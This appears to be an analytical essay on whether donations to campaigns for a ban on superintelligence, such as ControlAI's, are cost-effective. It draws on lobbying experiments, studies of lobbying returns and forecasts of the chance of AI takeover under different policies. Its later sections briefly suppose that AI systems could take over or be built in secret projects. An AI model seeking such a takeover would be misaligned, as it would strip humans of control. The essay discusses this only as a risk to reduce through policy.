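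The bills in the veteran's experiment were largely finished by the time he held his meetings. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when legislators are choosing subjects and drafting texts. This fits ControlAI's record in Britain, where its clearest influence was on the wording of NC12 and of Sobel's bill. A bill needs only one MP to introduce it, so an experiment that measures the average effect on 200 legislators could fail to detect lobbying that persuaded one of them to introduce a bill.

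Lobbied legislators may also influence their colleagues in the control group. This spillover raises support in the control group and makes the lobbying look less effective than it was. In the Southern legislature, most members shared a suite of offices with one or two others. *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow* (Zelizer 2019) compared legislators whose officemates had received information with those whose officemates had not. The effect on officemates was 80 percent as large as the direct effect and appeared a few weeks later.

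The 80 percent figure is very uncertain, though. In *Supplementary Materials for "Is Position-Taking Contagious?"*, Zelizer (2018) estimates that, in an experiment with both a staffer and an advocate, the staffer's briefings raised support by 4.4 points (standard error 3.7) among the legislators he briefed and 6.4 points (standard error 3.0) among their officemates. Even after allowing for spillover to officemates, the advocate's direct effect was only 0.7 points.

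Evidence from elsewhere is weaker still. In *Information Spillovers*, Coppock (2014) reanalysed Butler and Nickerson's New Mexico experiment and concluded that spillover doubled its total effect, but a coding error had produced that result. In the 2016 correction, Coppock found too little evidence to say that the information had spread at all.

New Hampshire's 20-point effect is probably an overestimate of what the next such campaign would achieve, because very large effects are suspect in general. Camp and colleagues mention the "piranha problem", the idea that many separate influences can't all have large, consistent effects on the same behaviour. If three emails could reliably move 20 percent of votes, party leaders, newspapers and rival campaigns would be undoing one another's work every day. Small experiments also tend to produce exaggerated estimates, because only a large estimate can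 be distinguished from chance in a small sample, and researchers find striking results easier to publish.

### From American states to Westminster

Most of these experiments took place in American state legislatures, where members often decide for themselves how to vote on minor bills. In the Commons, party whips tell MPs how to vote on almost anything the government cares about, as Labour's did on Zero Hour's bill. So lobbying is very unlikely to have a 12-point effect on individual votes, like the one in Michigan, when the government opposes the bill.

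Effects on what MPs say could carry over more easily, because asking a written question or signing a letter, like cosponsoring a bill or posting a tweet, rarely breaks a party rule. But an experiment that found such an effect would not show whether backbenchers' statements change what the government decides. A few ministers and advisers make those decisions, and there are too few of them to learn much by randomly assigning half to a briefing. Congress is somewhere in between, since its members have more freedom than British MPs but its leaders decide which bills come to a vote.

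The messages were also different from a warning about AI. The experiments concerned preventing bullying, helping veterans and funding colleges, which few legislators oppose in principle. None involved telling legislators that a technology could cause human extinction, or asking them to support a ban on something that some of the world's richest companies are trying to build. Those companies can lobby against a ban, whereas nobody outside the experiment lobbied on the veterans' bills.

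In the standard "cheap talk" model of lobbying, which Camp and colleagues discuss, legislators learn little from someone whose goals they consider extreme, because such a person would say the same thing whatever the truth was. A campaigner who wants to ban superintelligence has this problem. Camp and colleagues also cite models in which lobbyists can have more influence when legislators can verify the message. ControlAI's use of the 2023 statement fits these models, because any MP can check that the heads of AI companies signed it, and they had commercial reasons not to. This could make ControlAI more persuasive than the veteran was, but only an experiment on its own briefings could show whether it does.

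### How to test AI briefings

Suppose that over six months, 5 percent of MPs would make a public statement about superintelligence without a briefing, and that a briefing would raise this to 12 percent. Researchers usually want a trial with 80 percent power, which means a four in five chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size. They also usually test at the 5 percent level, so that a useless briefing would seem to make a difference in only one trial in twenty. The number of legislators needed in each group is then:

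```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²
  = 7.84 × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.12 × 0.88] ÷ 0.07²
  = 7.84 × 0.1531 ÷ 0.0049
  ≈ 245
```

p₁ is the rate without a briefing and p₂ is the rate with one. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. The terms in square brackets measure how much the results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the effect, detecting an effect half as large requires nearly four times as many legislators.

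The House of Commons has 650 members, enough for two groups of 245, but most MPs assigned to a briefing won't attend. If only one in eleven accepts, a seven-point effect on those who attend becomes an effect of about 0.6 points on the whole group, and the trial would need about 19,500 MPs in each group.

ControlAI could avoid this problem by randomising the order in which it briefs legislators who have already agreed to a meeting. Whenever 20 have accepted, it could draw lots, meet ten of them straight away and schedule the other ten for six months later. Everyone would still get a briefing, and those waiting would serve as a control group of people who were just as willing to meet. The campaign can leave out of the draw any legislators it needs to brief without delay, as the college's lobbyist did with party leaders.

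Some legislators would lose interest or cancel while they waited, and the staff would have to turn down a willing MP during a week when a debate was coming up. Researchers would also have to count the cancelled briefings as if they had happened, because dropping those legislators would leave only the keenest ones in the delayed group.

Even so, the sample would be small. If ControlAI had randomised all 140 of its introductory briefings in Britain up to February 2026, with 70 legislators in each group, it could have reliably detected a rise in the share of legislators making statements from 5 percent to about 20 percent. It would have had only a one in three chance of detecting a rise to 12 percent.

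| What the trial compares | Without briefing | With briefing | Needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures, if briefings work as well as the 48.5% conversion rate suggests | 5% | 48.5% | 13 |
| Public statements | 5% | 12% | 245 |
| Public statements, if half the effect spills over to the control group | 8.5% | 12% | about 1,170 |
| Public statements, if one in eleven accepts the briefing | 5% | 5.6% | about 19,500 |

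The effect on signatures would be much easier to test. The formula is unreliable for groups as small as 13, but 20 legislators in each group would probably be enough, so ControlAI could have run this trial with its first 40 briefings. It would also need to email the statement to the legislators still waiting for a briefing and ask them to sign, because otherwise the trial would mix up the effect of the briefing with the effect of being asked.

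To measure public statements, the researchers would need to decide in advance which statements count. People who don't know which legislators were briefed should then search the speeches, questions and posts. Scott, Collier and colleagues similarly used a randomised trial to study how state legislators use research in public (*SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*).

Spillover is the hardest problem, because ControlAI tries to cause it by asking everyone it briefs to suggest a colleague. If an MP briefed in March persuades one who is waiting until September, the control group's rate rises and the briefing appears to have less effect than it did. If half the effect spilled over, the measured gap would fall from 7 points to 3.5, and the Commons has far too few MPs for a trial to detect a gap that small. A trial could also overstate the effect if an MP on the waiting list dropped a planned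 question about superintelligence because a briefed colleague had asked one first.

One solution is to randomise groups of MPs who talk to each other, such as party colleagues from neighbouring constituencies, and to brief every willing MP in a group at the same time. But MPs in the same group tend to behave alike, so each one adds less information. With groups of five and a modest correlation of 0.1 within groups, the trial would need 40 percent more MPs, or 686 in total, which is more than sit in the House of Commons.

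Britain is also no longer a good place to run the experiment, because ControlAI has already briefed dozens of MPs and many more know someone on its list. The American states would be better because they have more than 7,300 legislators in 50 separate legislatures. A campaign could brief members in some states and leave others until later, with little risk that the briefed legislators would tell the others about it. Fifty states still isn't many to randomise, and a state legislator has less power over AI companies than a member of Congress. But California's SB 53 shows that a state can pass a law that binds the largest developers.

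## Statistical studies of what lobbying buys

Researchers can randomly assign legislators to get a phone call, but they can't randomly assign whole industries to stop lobbying, so they have to study whether lobbying changes laws by comparing the issues and companies they find. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, cites de Figueiredo and Richter's review *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* on the two main statistical problems. One is omitted variables. For example, a friendly president might encourage a group to spend more and also help it win. The other is selection, because groups choose which fights to enter. Lobbying looks more effective than it is if groups mostly enter fights they expect to win, and less effective if they spend most when they are likely to lose.

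### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

Many studies of lobbying cover only famous fights or bills that reached a vote. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, instead drew organisations at random from federal lobbying reports, giving more weight to the most active. They asked a lobbyist at each one which issue he or she had most recently dealt with. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to the fees of social workers in nursing homes. Between 1999 and 2002 they interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials about who was on each side, and they followed every issue for about four years.

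Policy was unchanged on 68 of the 98 issues after two years and on 58 after four. The richer side won about half the time. The side that spent more on lobbying won on 52 percent of the 64 issues where spending could be compared.

This doesn't prove that money is useless. Groups commit more when a serious opponent appears, so the two sides' resources tended to rise and fall together, and heavy spending is partly a sign of strong opposition. Rich and poor groups also often worked on the same side. Existing policy already reflects earlier lobbying, so an industry that won years ago may now need only to keep what it has.

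Only 19 issues had a large imbalance in resources. Advocates of change had the advantage on 12 issues, and policy changed on 5 of those, about the same rate as in the whole sample. Defenders of existing policy had the advantage on the other 7, and policy changed on one. The samples are small, but they suggest that money is more useful for stopping a change than for winning one.

The study also includes a statistical model that accounts for other influences. In the table, a side with few resources compared with its opponents is at the 20th percentile, and a side with many is at the 80th.

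| Side | Chance of success within two years, few resources | Chance of success within two years, many resources |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to change policy | 17% | 32% |
| Defends existing policy | 76% | 94% |

The gain for challengers is similar in size, but they start with a much lower chance of success. Their gain had disappeared after four years, so perhaps their resources mostly sped up changes that would have happened anyway.

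The president's position mattered more than money. Groups seeking to change a policy had a 24 percent chance of winning some change within two years if the administration did not defend the policy, and a 6 percent chance if it did. A campaign to ban superintelligence is seeking a change in policy, and the British and United States governments both currently oppose it. Supporters of California's SB 53, which is already law, would have the easier job of defending it.

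Lobbying can also fail without organised opposition. In 1999, telephone companies and nearly 100 allied groups tried to abolish a 3 percent tax on phone bills. They had money, public support and no organised opponents, and only two members of the House of Representatives voted against their bill. But the Senate's leaders had other priorities, and by the next Congress the budget surplus that would have paid for the tax cut was gone.

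Averages like these could hide a few groups that regularly win. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that an entrenched top tier influences policy, even though total spending on the two sides cancels out. Baumgartner and colleagues tested a similar idea using *Fortune* magazine's list of the 25 most powerful lobbying organisations. Sides with more of these organisations were no more successful, and on 17 issues the organisations opposed each other.

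### A return of 22,000 percent

The most famous estimate of the return on lobbying concerns a single tax break. In 2004 Congress gave American companies one year to bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of the usual 35 percent. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, calculated that companies lobbying for it gained more than $220 for every dollar they spent, a return of 22,000 percent. Tax Research UK's *22,000%* (2009) reproduces a newspaper report of the underlying totals, in which 93 companies spent $283 million and saved more than $62 billion.

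Dividing one total by the other assumes that Congress would have done nothing without the lobbying, which is doubtful. Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014), in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, explain that a trade ruling had put pressure on Congress to repeal an export subsidy, and the repeal freed about $50 billion. A large tax cut for companies had been unlikely until then, but Congress was now looking for a use for the money, and the companies argued for this one. The tax cut was therefore partly a result of the trade ruling.

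Companies with more money abroad had more reason to lobby, and Chen and colleagues tried to correct for this. For each company, they found the member of Congress who had received the most in donations from it, and measured how conservative that member was. A company with a conservative ally should need to lobby less for a tax cut, however much money it has abroad. Using only the differences in lobbying that this predicted, they estimated that an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with $32 million in tax savings for the median company. They designed the method to give an upper bound, but the estimate is still only about a seventh of the earlier figure.

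Even $32 per dollar is a poor guide to what a donor would get. Companies could use the new tax rate whether or not they had lobbied for it, so comparing companies can't show how much the lobbying raised the chance that Congress would pass it. Researchers also chose this tax break after it had succeeded. A fair average would include what companies spent lobbying for tax breaks that failed.

### Small effects on valuable policies

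Kang's study of energy legislation covers 538 policies that appeared in bills in Congress in 2007 and 2008, including those that failed. Only 45 became law. Kang tracked policies instead of bills because Congress often moves a provision from one bill to another. A tax credit for solar energy, for instance, failed in an energy bill and then passed as part of the bank bailout.

Companies report their total lobbying spending but not how much they spent on each policy. Kang estimated the spending on each policy with a model in which four groups of companies (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables) each spend until the last dollar brings in one dollar of expected benefit. Kang estimated that lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by an average of only 0.05 percentage points, but that the companies' average return was between 137 and 152 percent.

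The two results are compatible because the policies were worth so much. The table uses Kang's estimates to show this for a supporter with no rivals who spends on a policy that would otherwise have no chance. The policy is worth $770 million, Kang's average for one that directly affects renewable energy companies.

| Spending | Rise in the policy's chance (points) | Expected benefit | Benefit minus spending |
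|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.005 | $38,500 | $37,500 |
| $66,000 | 0.017 | $131,000 | $65,000 |
| $3,000,000 | 0.050 | $385,000 | −$2,615,000 |

The renewables group spent an average of $66,000 per policy. At that level, its expected return is roughly double its spending, although the lobbying will almost certainly have no effect. If the group spent $3 million, it could expect to lose most of the money, because each additional dollar has less effect than the one before. The average return can therefore be high even when the return on additional spending is very low.

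The method also guarantees some positive return. If companies stop spending when the last dollar just pays for itself, and earlier dollars do more, the average dollar must return more than it cost. Kang checked the estimated policy values against 27 policies that authorised a specific amount of government spending. These averaged $736 million, close to the $770 million in the example. This supports the estimated values but doesn't directly test the effect of lobbying.

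In an article about the research, Kang (2015) estimates that a lone opponent of a policy that would otherwise certainly pass has to spend $3 million or more to lower its chance of passing by 1.2 percentage points. A lone supporter who spends the same amount raises the chance by at most 0.05 points. Blocking is easier because a proposal has to survive committees, votes in both chambers and a possible presidential veto, and an opponent has to stop it at only one of these stages.

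If the curve for supporters also applied to a campaign for a ban on superintelligence, $1 million would raise the chance of a law by about 0.036 percentage points. The analyst in the first section's example guessed one percentage point, nearly 30 times as much. With the analyst's other guesses unchanged, the risk reduction for $1 million would fall from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 280,000.

There are two reasons not to take that number literally. Kang left environmental groups out of the model, so the estimates describe companies. They also cover only policies that had already been introduced, and Kang warns that lobbying may have more effect on which policies Congress considers. ControlAI's clearest influence in Britain was of this kind. Still, an advocate who expects $1 million to add a full point should explain why their campaign would be so much more effective than the energy industry's.

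### A climate bill with even odds

Lobbying can have a much larger effect on a bill that has a real chance of passing. The Waxman–Markey bill of 2009, which would have limited American carbon emissions, passed the House but failed in the Senate. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against it, according to the University of Chicago's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*.

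Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode studied that spending in 2019. According to emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy*, they compared companies' share prices with the odds in a prediction market on whether the bill would pass. They classed a company as an expected winner if its shares rose when the odds of passage rose, and as an expected loser if its shares fell. They calculated that lobbying cut the bill's chances from 55 to 42 percent. EPIC, the university's energy policy institute, adds that the expected winners spent more, but the expected losers' lobbying had more effect per dollar.

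The 13-point effect is far larger than any in Kang's study, where the most affected policy moved by only 0.4 points. This must be partly because companies concentrated huge sums on one bill that was close to passing, whereas more than 70 percent of Kang's policies never got out of committee. The two methods may also give different estimates of how much a dollar of lobbying does. But in both studies, opponents appear to have the advantage.

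### What the AI industry spends

In arguments about funding, advocates often compare two US figures for 2025: more than $100 million of federal lobbying by the AI industry and $310,000 by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a ratio of over 300 to 1. Both figures come originally from reports that lobbyists must file under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, but they measure different things.

The $310,000 is one organisation's spending on lobbying. The industry figure must be an estimate, because the reports list the issues a client lobbied on but not how much was spent on each. It appears to be based on the income of outside lobbying firms, which earned almost $92 million from AI-related issues in the first three quarters of the year. If so, it includes every client with an interest in AI, whatever their position, and excludes companies' own lobbyists. Eight large technology companies spent $36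 million on lobbying in the first half of 2025, but that total covers all subjects, not just AI.

The comparison also sets a whole industry against a single group, although Americans for Responsible Innovation and others lobby for safety rules too. The industry isn't united, since Anthropic has endorsed SB 53 and funded advocates of AI safeguards. Baumgartner and colleagues note that the reports exclude efforts to get the public to contact Congress, so most of ControlAI's advertising and email campaigns would not appear. Election spending isn't included either. A complete account would probably still show the industry far ahead, but nobody has published the data needed to measure the gap.

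Britain doesn't require companies to report what they spend on lobbying ministers, so the evidence there consists of records of meetings. lgonza used government departments' disclosures and the official register of consultant lobbyists to identify the 530 meetings with the AI industry and its supporters. More than half, 314, were at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The total leaves out companies' informal contacts and meetings with MPs and special advisers, so the true number is higher.

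lgonza reports 8.7 industry voices for every other voice at that department, which implies about 36 meetings with everyone else. But lgonza also gives the number of non-industry meetings as 28, which would make the ratio 11 to 1. Google and its AI company DeepMind alone had 37 meetings. The imbalance is large either way, but a meeting about AI may not be about regulation. A minister might meet Google to discuss investment or the use of AI in hospitals.

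### Does opposition make extra money worth more or less?

Advocates who cite these imbalances usually conclude that safety lobbying is neglected, so a little more money would have a large effect. Someone could also conclude that safety lobbying is hopeless, because the industry can outspend any increase.

Diminishing returns support the first view. In Kang's model, doubling a group's spending raises its effect by only 22 percent, so an extra dollar has about five times as much effect for a group that has spent $310,000 as for one that has spent $3.1 million. Meng and Rode also found diminishing returns on both sides of the climate bill, according to emLab. But lobbying may need a minimum investment before it achieves anything. The Center for AI Policy ran out of money while it was still building relationships, and in Baumgartner's sample, the advocates of hearing tests for infants worked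 for a decade before Congress funded a small programme.

Being outspent is also less decisive than it might seem. In Baumgartner's sample, citizen groups spent on average about a sixth as much on lobbying as businesses did. But on 16 issues where businesses faced citizen groups allied with unions or professional associations, the businesses won 9 and the coalitions won 7.

In Kang's model, an opponent who spends $3 million reduces a policy's chance of passing by about 1.2 percent of its initial value. The reduction in percentage points is therefore larger for policies that were more likely to pass.

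| Chance before any lobbying | $3 million in support adds (points) | $3 million against removes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.049 | 0.012 |
| 8% | 0.046 | 0.095 |
| 55% | 0.022 | 0.655 |

When a policy is very unlikely to pass, a dollar from supporters changes its chance more than a dollar from opponents, because opponents can't lower that chance much further. Above a chance of about 4 percent, opponents' dollars have the larger effect. Opponents' spending lowers the policy's chance, but $3 million of it reduces the effect of the supporters' next dollar by only about 1 percent. So if the industry's spending were fixed, the imbalance in spending would be a weak reason to give up.

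However, Baumgartner and colleagues found that when one side mobilises, its rivals often do too. If spending $3 million in support of a policy with an 8 percent chance of passing provoked $3 million in opposition, the opposing money would lower that chance by twice as much as the supporting money raised it, leaving the policy less likely to pass than before the campaign. AI companies could respond quickly because they already employ lobbyists.

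Extra money therefore looks most valuable early in a campaign, when the work is introducing legislators to the subject and getting texts proposed, and opponents have little reason to react. It is harder to justify spending a small budget on trying to pass a serious bill that an industry has decided to stop, unless the government supports the bill or other well-funded groups join the campaign.

### Is extinction an ordinary contest of interests?

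ControlAI thinks its opponents' money matters less than usual. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour argue that in most big-budget political campaigns, each side has to match the other's spending. Their American examples are the 2024 campaigns on abortion (about $400 million) and marijuana (about $185 million), and the campaign on Proposition 22, a Californian ballot measure on drivers for companies like Uber (about $220 million). They think a campaign against ASI, by contrast, mostly has to inform people, because "approximately no one wants to die from ASI", whatever their wealth or party. They also expect attempts to confuse the public to work less well on such a clear-cut issue.

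Something like this happened in two of Baumgartner's 98 issues. In one, Congress passed a law to protect hospital staff from needle injuries, and nobody voted against it. In the other, environmentalists and car makers united behind removing sulphur from petrol after a study showed that it would cut pollution. The oil refineries that opposed the change struggled to argue against the scientific consensus.

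AI policy lacks that consensus. Nearly everyone opposes human extinction, but people disagree about how likely superintelligence is to cause it and whether a ban would help. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny can oppose a ban and still want to protect humanity's survival. In the House of Lords debates of January 2026, peers raised doubts about both the risk and the value of a ban. Companies that expect to profit from advanced AI have a reason to promote such doubts, and unlike the refineries, they can find experts who share them.

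Miotti and colleagues say that a ban would mean "forgoing economic and military advantages", and that its supporters might need an expensive mixture of rewards and penalties to bring in reluctant countries. So even if every country would be better off with the ban, their interests would still conflict, and each might prefer that the others stop first. Climate change also threatens people of all parties and incomes, though much less completely than extinction would, and there was still a $700 million fight over Waxman–Markey.

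ControlAI has recruited legislators from several parties without meeting much organised resistance, but this does not settle whether extinction risk is an exception. Kang and Baumgartner both observe that opponents often stay quiet about proposals that have little chance of passing, and the industry has had no need to campaign against Sobel's bill while the government opposes it. The answer will only become clear when a ban has enough support to threaten the companies' plans.

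## Estimates built on judgement: the chance of a ban for $50 million a year

ControlAI believes it doesn't need to outspend its opponents, and it bases a very ambitious estimate on that belief. In April 2026, Miotti and colleagues wrote that the organisation would have about a 10 percent chance of winning an international ban on superintelligence with $50 million a year, and about a 30 percent chance with $500 million a year.

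These figures rest almost entirely on judgement, so the best way to assess them is to work out what someone must believe at each step to reach 10 percent, and how much the answer changes if those beliefs shift slightly.

### What the money would buy

| | $50 million a year | $500 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Advocates briefing Congress | About 18 | Two to three times as many, some with strong political networks |
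| Lobbying elsewhere | The current British effort, repeated in the other G7 countries and the EU, and more than tripled in Britain | More countries |
| Advertising | About $16 million, for roughly 2 billion views in the United States | Enough for every American to see the adverts at least a dozen times |
| Marketing staff | About 6, paid $100,000 to $200,000 | About 20, paid $200,000 to $400,000 |
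| Outreach to journalists, academics, religious leaders and others | One team, working in English-speaking countries | A separate team for each of the most important groups |

The smaller budget would also pay for about six people to lobby state legislatures, for researchers and lawyers to draft bills, and for support to local volunteer groups.

ControlAI's record provides a check on some of these plans. Miotti and colleagues say 18 advocates would have the capacity to meet every member of Congress within three to six months, but are unsure how many members would agree to meet in person. They also report that about one employee met 18 members in five months. At that rate, 18 advocates would need about eight months to meet all 535. lgonza's figures for the same 18 meetings (1.2 employees over nine months) imply a year and a half. Both calculations assume the remaining members are as willing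 to meet as the first 18.

The advertising plan depends heavily on price. A thousand views on YouTube cost about $9 on average, but the price ranges from $3 to $23, so $16 million could buy between 700 million and 5.3 billion views. With close to 700 million views, each American adult would see the adverts about three times. Miotti and colleagues think people need to see a message at least seven to ten times to remember it. In that case, ControlAI would do better to concentrate on a tenth of adults, who would each see the adverts about 30 times.

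ControlAI also expects its mailing list to grow from 180,000 people to 2 million within a year. About 2 percent of subscribers now contact their legislators when ControlAI asks them to. At that rate, one request to 2 million people would produce 40,000 messages, or about 90 for each member of the House of Representatives. In Bergan's Michigan experiment, 22 phone calls were enough to affect a legislator's vote, although calls may be more persuasive than emails. Miotti and colleagues expect the response rate to hold up fairly well as the list grows. If it fell to about 0.2 percent, each member would receive about nine messages.

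### Six barriers and a gut feeling

Miotti and colleagues explain the 10 percent in a footnote. They write that the probabilities come "mostly by gut feeling", and list the main barriers they considered:

1. ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while growing extremely fast.
2. Its practical assumptions, such as the number of views a dollar of advertising buys, turn out no worse than the low end of its ranges.
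3. The approach works at a scale of $50 million a year, and donors keep giving if a treaty takes longer than a year.
4. The issue becomes one of the ten most prominent in the United States and in two or three other major countries.
5. The governments that champion a ban understand the danger well enough to act effectively, and public debate doesn't get distracted or confused.
6. The major powers, including the United States and China, join the ban and try to enforce it worldwide. Failing that, the countries that do join are strong enough to stop the others from building superintelligence.

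If the six are independent and equally difficult, an overall chance of 10 percent requires about a 68 percent chance of passing each one:

```
0.68⁶ ≈ 10%
0.50⁶ ≈ 1.6%
0.82⁶ ≈ 30%
```

Lowering the chance of passing each barrier from 68 to 50 percent cuts the overall chance of a ban to about a sixth of its original value. The $500 million estimate requires an 82 percent chance at each barrier. Few people can tell by introspection whether they think a ban has a 50 percent or a 68 percent chance of getting past a particular political barrier.

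The barriers are unlikely to be equally difficult, because the first three mostly concern ControlAI itself and the other three concern the politics of several countries. Suppose the chance is 80 percent for each of the first three, 30 percent for the issue becoming prominent, 40 percent for governments then acting on a good understanding of it, and 20 percent for an effective international ban after that. Multiplying these gives a 1.2 percent chance of a ban. With 90 percent for each of the first three and 60, 60 and 40 percent for the others, the chance is just over 10 percent. ControlAI's record so far doesn't rule out either set of numbers.

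One of the authors later described how they had reached their own figure. They first estimated the chance of passing each barrier, assuming the campaign had passed the earlier ones. Then they worried that people who estimate this way can push the answer as low as they like by adding more barriers, so they stopped calculating and used their overall impression, which the exercise had lowered slightly.

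The worry is reasonable. Splitting a barrier in two shouldn't change the total, so if the chance of passing the whole barrier is 68 percent, the chance of passing each half should be about 82 percent. But people tend to give each half a figure close to what they would have given the whole, and a 68 percent chance of passing each of twelve barriers leaves only a 1 percent chance of passing them all. This is a good reason to distrust a low total from a long list, but not a reason to trust a gut feeling, because people can also be overconfident about a single large question.

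Two of the authors guessed separately, and both arrived at figures close to 10 and 30 percent. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they came from different organisations. They share a plan, a record and a wish for the plan to succeed, so any mistake in their common view of politics would affect both guesses.

### Diminishing returns to scale

On ControlAI's two estimates, the first $50 million of annual budget adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a ban, or 0.2 points per million dollars. The next $450 million adds another 20 points, or about 0.04 per million. A donor who accepts both estimates should value each later dollar less than a quarter as much as each earlier one.

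Advertising accounts for part of the decline. Miotti and colleagues expect that spending 30 times as much on adverts would bring only 10 to 15 times as many views, or four times as many in the worst case. They also think a campaign this large may run out of people whom adverts alone can mobilise. On the other hand, people might start to hear about the issue from one another and see it as a normal political subject, which would raise the returns. They consider it a "fool's errand" to predict the net effect. The 30 percent estimate is therefore even less certain than the 10 percent estimate.

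Neither figure applies to budgets below $50 million a year, the range most relevant to donors now. If the same pattern held there, with ten times the money tripling the chance, $5 million a year would give about a 3 percent chance, and the earliest donations would be by far the most valuable. But Miotti and colleagues describe ControlAI as underfunded compared with what it needs for "an actual shot". If they mean the chance is close to zero until the budget approaches $50 million, a donor who gives $1 million achieves very little unless others provide the rest. They also say the threshold could be anywhere between $30 million and $80 million.

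### From a ban to a reduction in risk

Miotti and colleagues estimate only the chance of a ban. To compare their campaign with other uses of money, a donor also needs an estimate of R, the amount by which a ban would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has published tentative estimates of the risk that AI systems take over under several levels of political will. He puts the risk at about 45 percent in what he calls Plan D, which is roughly today's world, where a handful of people inside each AI company try to make its systems safe. In Plan A, where governments reach a strong international agreement, enforce it and slow AI development down, he puts the risk at about 7 percent, which is 38 percentage points lower.

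If a ban lowers the risk as much as Plan A does, and the campaign needs three years of funding at $50 million, the calculation is:

```
10% × 38 points ÷ $150 million ≈ 0.025 points per $1 million
```

That is a reduction of about 1 in 4,000 per million dollars, two and a half times the central guess of the imaginary analyst in the first section. If the chance of a ban is 0.1 percent instead of 10 percent, the reduction is only 1 in 400,000 per million dollars.

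Greenblatt has since become less optimistic about Plan A and now puts its risk at about 19 percent. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who has worked with him, thinks both plans are more dangerous than Greenblatt does. Lifland gives a 72 percent chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan A and 25 percent under Plan D, or risks of 28 and 75 percent (Hamamoto, 2026, *What Is AI 2040?*). The table shows how the result changes with these figures and some other assumptions.

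| Assumption changed | Risk reduction per $1 million (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.025 |
| Greenblatt's newer figure for Plan A | 0.017 |
| Lifland's figures for both plans | 0.031 |
| Five years of funding instead of three | 0.015 |
| 30% chance of a ban, at $500 million a year | 0.008 |
| 50% chance at each barrier | 0.004 |
| 0.1% chance of a ban | 0.00025 |

Better evidence about the chance of a ban would help most, because the plausible range for that chance changes the estimate by a factor of 100, while the forecasters' disagreement about takeover risk changes it by less than a factor of two.

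The calculation also attributes the full 10 percent to the campaign, which is right only if a ban would otherwise be impossible. Greenblatt, Lifland and three of their co-authors put the chance of Plan A happening at 3 to 15 percent, according to Hamamoto. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, give 5 to 20 percent for Plan A or something like it. None of these estimates is conditional on ControlAI getting $50 million a year. If a strong agreement has an 8 percent chance without the extra money and 12 percent with it, ΔP is 4 percentage points, and the result falls from 0.025 to 0.010.

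### A ban is not the same as Plan A

Greenblatt's figure is for Plan A, so applying it to a ban is an assumption, and the two policies differ in important ways. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A through a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a plan in which developers would keep improving AI in monitored data centres until it matched the best human experts, and then pause. Billions of these systems would work on making superintelligence safe, and development would resume once they had succeeded. ControlAI wants to prohibit superintelligence and its precursors, including automated AI research, which Plan A relies on. Such a ban would avoid the danger of trusting AI systems to do safety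 research, but would also lose whatever they would have discovered.

ControlAI's proposal is closer to Plan S, in which governments shut down frontier development. Lifland's comparison gives no risk figure for Plan S, and the plan's likely effect is disputed. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the Plan A team is sympathetic to a shutdown but thinks it would be unstable and hard to win support for. It also quotes Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who doubts that Plan A would work as written and sees more hope in a shutdown. R could therefore be larger for a ban than for Plan A if Soares is right, or smaller if the Plan A team is.

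The value of a ban depends heavily on how long it would last. Astral Codex Ten notes that the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. A government could also cheat. The plan's designers expect to find 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, and calculate that a secret project using the rest would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms would make dangerous AI easier to build in secret. A ban that held for five years and achieved nothing else might only postpone the risk.

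The 45 percent for the world without a ban also needs care, because the alternative to a ban isn't always Plan D. Governments might regulate AI at home, or a leading company might use its head start to work on safety. Lifland thinks a takeover is less likely in both cases than in an all-out race. Weighting his estimates for the alternatives by the midpoint of the range of odds that the five authors give each one lowers the average risk without Plan A from 75 percent to about 65, and the benefit of Plan A from 47 percentage points to 37.

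### Should anyone trust the 10 percent?

The estimate was originally titled "$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI". One reader objected that the only argument for this claim was the footnote about gut feeling, and that the text gave no reason why the larger budget would give 30 percent instead of 3 or 0.3 percent. The authors at first defended the title but then replaced it with one that mentions only the budget, which the reader accepted.

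The same reader thought ControlAI was greatly overestimating its chances and asked for evidence that its predictions usually come true. Other readers thought this was unfair. They argued that people worried about AI often use rough probabilities to express how confident they are, and that being good at prediction markets may have little to do with running a non-profit. The critic replied that annual reports would be enough if they compared the costs and results ControlAI had expected from its programmes with the actual ones.

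That request seems reasonable, and ControlAI could meet it before knowing whether a treaty will pass. It could publish a forecast of how many members of Congress will agree to meet, how many subscribers it will gain for each $1 million, or what share of those subscribers will write to a legislator, then report the results. Accurate forecasts would directly support its judgement about the second barrier and give some reason to trust its judgement about the others, though they wouldn't show that it can predict when China will sign a treaty.

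Greenblatt's figures have a similar limitation. He came second out of 413 entrants in a 2025 contest to forecast AI progress, according to thezvi. This is a reason to take his views on AI capabilities seriously, but his estimate of takeover risk is untested because no takeover attempt of that kind has happened.

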